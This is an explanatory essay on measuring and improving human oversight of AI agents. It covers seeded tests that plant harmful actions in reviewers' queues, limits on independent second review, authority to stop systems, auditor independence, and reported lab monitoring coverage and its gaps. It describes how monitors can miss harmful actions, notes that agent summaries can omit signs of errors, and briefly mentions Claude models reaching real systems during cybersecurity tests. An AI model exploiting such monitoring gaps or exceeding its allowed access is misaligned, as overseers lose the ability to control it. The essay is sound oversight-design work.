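European rules normally require airport screeners to stop examining X-ray images after 20 minutes and take a break or change tasks. In a four-month trial at an international airport, Buser and colleagues (2023) had some screeners work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they examined images faster and missed more threats as the session went on. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) had also found that detection fell in long, busy sessions, starting within the first ten minutes.

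These results suggest that employers should shorten sessions when work is busy and could safely lengthen them when it is quiet. However, employers have the fewest people to spare during busy periods.

Rotation also takes up time when the work requires context. If a new person takes over a group of AI agents every 20 minutes and needs five minutes to understand what the agents are doing, a quarter of each shift is spent on the handover. Longer sessions with short breaks may work better for such jobs.

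Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which combines rotation with practice. The unassisted work takes longer. If an accountant spends three minutes on an invoice with AI and 15 without, doing one invoice in 20 by hand raises the time for all 20 from 60 minutes to 72. One in 20 may not be enough to preserve skill, but it gives the company an answer that the AI did not influence. Where the accountant and the AI disagree, someone can find out which was wrong.

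Ordinary work gives no practice at rare emergencies, so airline pilots rehearse them in simulators, typically every six months. A company could run a similar drill by letting a test agent delete files in a copy of its systems. It could then measure how long staff took to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

To find out whether any of these measures help, a company has to know how many errors its reviewers miss. Reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice, so the company can estimate the number with a seeded test, in which it places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers miss.

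Airports test X-ray screeners with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that they caught or missed an artificial threat. If they flag a bag that has no artificial threat, they are told so and treat their suspicion as real.

This lets researchers measure detection on the job, where real bombs almost never appear. The trial of hour-long sessions relied on it. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) used it to evaluate a computer-based training programme and found that trained screeners detected more of the projected threats, including kinds they had not practised on. This result is more encouraging than that of the laboratory experiment, in which planting one letter did not help people find another.

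The scores are much less informative about individual screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) advised airports to pool a lot of data before judging anyone, to use a large and representative library of threats, and to account for how hard each image is to judge. A knife is much harder to recognise edge-on than from the side, so a screener who happens to get several edge-on knives may look careless.

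Artificial threats can also disrupt the work. US authorities switched the system off after September 11, 2001, because they feared delays and panic if screeners mistook an artificial threat for a real one, according to the US Government Accountability Office. They began bringing it back in 2003.

Even a good score on projected images wouldn't show that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had got mock explosives or weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These attempts also tested body scans and hand searches, which projected images can't test, so the result isn't a catch rate for people reading X-rays.

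### A seeded test for AI oversight

A company with 40 AI agents could test its reviewers by planting harmful actions in their queue, such as a command that copies a password to an outside server or a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Each would come with the kind of explanation an agent normally gives. The company would disconnect the planted actions so that approving one did nothing, and tell the reviewer straight after the decision that it was a test.

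The test should also include harmless look-alikes, such as the same payment with proof that the supplier had changed banks. Without them, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

A company can test different parts of its oversight by planting errors at different points. An error planted in the reviewer's queue tests only whether the reviewer notices it. An error planted among the agents' actions, before any automated filter, also tests whether it reaches a person. A drill with a running agent also tests whether staff can stop the agent in time.

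Suppose the company plants 100 errors in the queue and the reviewers catch 80. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The interval narrows slowly as the company plants more errors. If the reviewers caught 320 of 400, it would still run from about 76% to 84%.

The company can use the catch rate to estimate how many real harmful actions got past its reviewers:

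missed = stopped × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

If the reviewers stopped 40 real harmful actions over the same period, they probably missed about 10 (40 × 0.2 / 0.8). The ends of the confidence interval give a range of about 6 to 16. Without the test, the company would know only about the 40 the reviewers stopped.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little of their time. A reviewer who handles 20 requests an hour sees 800 in a 40-hour week. If one in 100 is a planted error, the reviewer sees eight a week and spends 24 minutes on them. The look-alikes would add to this, and somebody has to write convincing examples.

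At that rate, one reviewer would take more than 12 weeks to see 100 planted errors. A team of ten would together see 100 in just over a week, but each reviewer would see only about ten. The interval for a reviewer who caught eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%. The company could therefore learn quickly whether the team was missing too much, but it would have little basis for ranking individual reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss seems enough to justify a break but not retraining, since even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five.

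A company could also use planted errors to set its workload limit, by comparing catch rates at 10 and 16 requests an hour. This would take a long time, because the company would have to plant about 290 errors at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

### How seeded tests mislead

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because the people who write them tend to draw on incidents they know about, which reviewers may have learned to recognise. If the reviewers in the example, who stopped 40 harmful actions, caught 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, then 60 harmful actions got through, not the 10 estimated from the planted errors.

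Planting errors to test reviewers also makes errors more common, which makes reviewers better at finding them. If two real actions in 1,000 are harmful and the company plants another ten, reviewers see six times as many harmful actions. If the company stops planting errors after a good result, its catch rate could fall.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if their scores affect their pay. For example, planted payments might always involve the same invented supplier, or colleagues might warn each other. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. One safeguard is to report results only for teams.

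A reviewer who expects tests may also dismiss a real attack as another test. Airport screeners avoid this because the machine immediately shows them whether a threat was artificial. A company's reviewers likewise need to treat every suspicious action by its agents as real until the system confirms that it was planted.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors should together catch 96%, since both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This assumes they work independently and are each as careful as they would be alone.

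If each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and their individual catch rates fall to 60%, together they catch 84%. That is four percentage points more than one reviewer alone, at twice the cost to the company.

Two reviewers may also depend on the same information. Suppose both read a summary written by the agent, and the summary leaves out all sign of 15% of the errors. Neither reviewer can catch those. If each catches 80% of all errors, including almost all of the visible ones, the two together catch only about 85%. Help Net Security describes how this can happen in code review, where even a sharp reviewer tends to accept the explanation an agent submits with its work.

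Second checks at one children's hospital were rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses there give 5,140 doses of medicine, of which the rules required a second nurse to check 3,563. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. In 3,296, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer the second nurse was supposed to work out. Where the rules required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work.

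A company can make a second review more useful by hiding the first reviewer's decision and giving the second reviewer a different source, such as the raw record of what the agent did. The two reviewers could also have different expertise, since a security engineer and an accountant looking at the same payment are less likely to make the same mistake than two accountants. A second review can double the cost, so it suits a few serious decisions better than every routine command.

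### Permission to stop

An overseer who notices a problem still has to be willing to stop the work. At Toyota, an assembly worker who sees a fault pulls a cord that calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that workstation. This means a false alarm causes little disruption, so workers have less reason to hesitate. A company could similarly let any reviewer pause one AI agent immediately and give a supervisor five minutes to decide whether to pause the rest.

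People may not intervene even when their organisation promises not to punish them for it. Pilots should abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, and many airlines promise not to penalise them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots continued about 97% of unstable approaches. Nearly all of these end safely, so pilots learn from experience that continuing works. Abandoning a landing also uses fuel, takes time and carries some risks.

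To find out whether staff stop an AI system when they should, an organisation has to count the occasions when its rules called for a stop and compare them with the stops that people made. A company that reports three stops in a year might have a very safe system, or its staff might have ignored 97 other occasions when the rules called for a stop.

Somebody also has to have the authority to stop larger systems. Help Net Security reports that researchers from Oxford and SaferAI looked for evidence of this authority in the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval. The companies may have assigned these powers internally without disclosing it.

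### Separating the overseer, designer and auditor

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that organisations should design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Democracies guard against untrustworthy rulers by holding regular elections, dividing power and letting courts review decisions. Laux applies the same reasoning to people who oversee AI, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. The resulting principles include requiring justifications, limiting how long mandates last, making decisions collectively and limiting the powers of each institution.

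Organisations have good reason to keep the overseer, designer and auditor separate. Designers who write the tests for their own system will probably leave out the failures they didn't think of when building it, and overseers who audit themselves can't find the errors they missed. In a company with AI agents, one team could build the system, another could run the reviews and have the power to stop it, and a third could plant errors to test the reviewers and report the results to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the system's output. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody should oversee an output if they benefit from its approval. Uber's self-driving division, by contrast, made its head of operations the safety manager.

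Separating auditors from the people who build a system has drawbacks. The auditors may need months to learn where the system is weak, and a company with five employees can't have three teams. Staff who feel distrusted may also hide their mistakes, so the auditor needs to look for faults in the arrangement before looking for someone to blame.

An outside auditor can be more independent, but not if the company chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the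 plants went on to pollute less.

AI developers are now deciding how to arrange their own audits. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The first is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, an arrangement closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

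An independent auditor may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

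### What AI developers measure

According to figures Anthropic has published, about 30,000 of its own agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action on that platform before it runs, and a second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards.

| Stage | Reported figure |
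|---|---|
| Decisions analysed in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions blocked before they ran | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see 50, or at most about one in a million. At an hour each, one person could review all 50 in little more than a working week. Anthropic could therefore send people many more cases, including some chosen at random, without using much staff time.

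These figures don't measure how much harm the monitors missed. One block in 47,000 decisions comes to about 21,000 blocks in the month. If every block was justified and the monitors caught 90% of harmful actions, about 2,400 got through. If they caught half, about 21,000 got through. The block rate would be the same in either case, so only a test with planted errors or a careful audit could show which catch rate is right.

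Coverage figures also depend on what a company includes. The 100% figure applies to one platform. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, as of mid-July, Anthropic reviewed some other traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. That traffic included the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. At that rate, a single bad transcript had a one in 500 chance of being sampled.

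OpenAI's monitoring shows why an outside check is useful. OpenAI said the monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, Help Net Security reported in June. METR and Redwood Research then tested the system and, according to Diario TI, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor could have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the flaws they found. It also acknowledges that, outside its most advanced training runs, alerts reach the responsible staff only during working hours.

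Anthropic's November account, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), mainly describes the safeguards for a much larger team of agents. The 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the shared files and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed every action later.

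The time, the length of the proof and the amount of text are measurements. At the rates used earlier, one person would need 100,000 hours to read the roughly 2 billion tokens the agents produced. Anthropic would have needed about 3,500 people reading without a break to keep up during the run. The proof itself needed no human checking because a program verified each step.

It is harder to establish that the run was safe. The description shows that the agents had few ways to cause harm outside their sandboxes, which is good evidence about the limits but weaker evidence about the classifier and the monitor, because agents proving a theorem may do little that either would need to catch. A company whose agents handle payments or email couldn't cut them off from the internet, and no program could check all of their work.

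### What friction costs

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a broader set of changes for developers and employers. Several would slow reviewers down at important moments. Before approving a serious action, reviewers might have to record their own view or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Others would save reviewers' attention, for example by having an agent finish a whole unit of work before showing all the changes together.

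Employers would also watch for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If a person's reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise, they may be approving by habit. Employers would remove targets that reward reviewers for how much they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues believe that poor oversight can also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to check. Breaking this cycle requires measuring how reliable the approvals are, which could be done by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

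Mitchell and colleagues say that no single measure is enough and recommend using several together. Their position paper draws mostly on research about other kinds of automation. Some of its proposals, such as asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, have had mixed results.

They answer the objections that people will adapt to agents, that better tools will solve the problem and that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. A more practical objection is that the extra steps and staff could use up the time that automation saves. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and an agent can do it with ten minutes of human review, saving the company 50 minutes. Having the reviewer record a view first adds ten minutes, a second reviewer adds another ten, and breaks, practice and planted errors add 20% to the total. Oversight now takes 36 minutes, and the company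 saves only 24. If the task had taken a person 30 minutes, using the agent would add six minutes.

Automated monitoring costs money too. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time classifier can raise the cost of running a model by more than 20%. It also notes that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% report burnout. A company that skips monitoring can undercut one that pays for it, at least until something goes wrong.

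The objection is convincing against adding friction to every task. If the company in the example used the extra measures only for the riskiest tenth of its tasks, oversight would take an average of 12.6 minutes a task, and the company would still save more than 47 minutes. The extra 26 minutes on each of the riskiest tasks would cost $26 if a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. The extra checks would be worth that if, for example, one such task in 1,000 would otherwise cause a $100,000 loss and the checks would prevent half of those losses, saving an average of $50 a task. The company still has to identify the riskiest tasks, and planting errors in the others would help show whether it had.

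Sometimes the calculation will show that a task isn't worth automating, because it is dangerous enough to need careful review and short enough for a person to do directly. Automating such a task seems to save time only when the company skips the checking it should do.

### What an outsider could ask for

Customers, regulators and journalists rarely get to watch overseers at work, but they can ask for figures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the ones that Anthropic proposes for AI agents: how much of their activity it monitors, how long a review takes and how often it flags something. These figures help outsiders judge coverage and response time, but outsiders would also need to know how much the reviewers miss, how busy they are and whether anyone ever stops the system.

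| Measure | What to ask for | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of all actions that a monitor checks before they run, afterwards or never, and the share that a person sees | The company leaves out its least monitored systems |
| Catch rate | The share of planted errors that reviewers stop, with the number planted and the false alarm rate | The planted errors are too easy or too familiar |
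| Response time | The time from a harmful action to a stop, including the slowest cases and those at night | The clock starts only when someone opens the alert |
| Workload | Requests per reviewer at the busiest times, and what happens to the excess | A daily average hides the peaks |
| Stops used | The number of times staff stopped a system, and the number of times the rules required it | Staff don't record the occasions when they should have stopped it |
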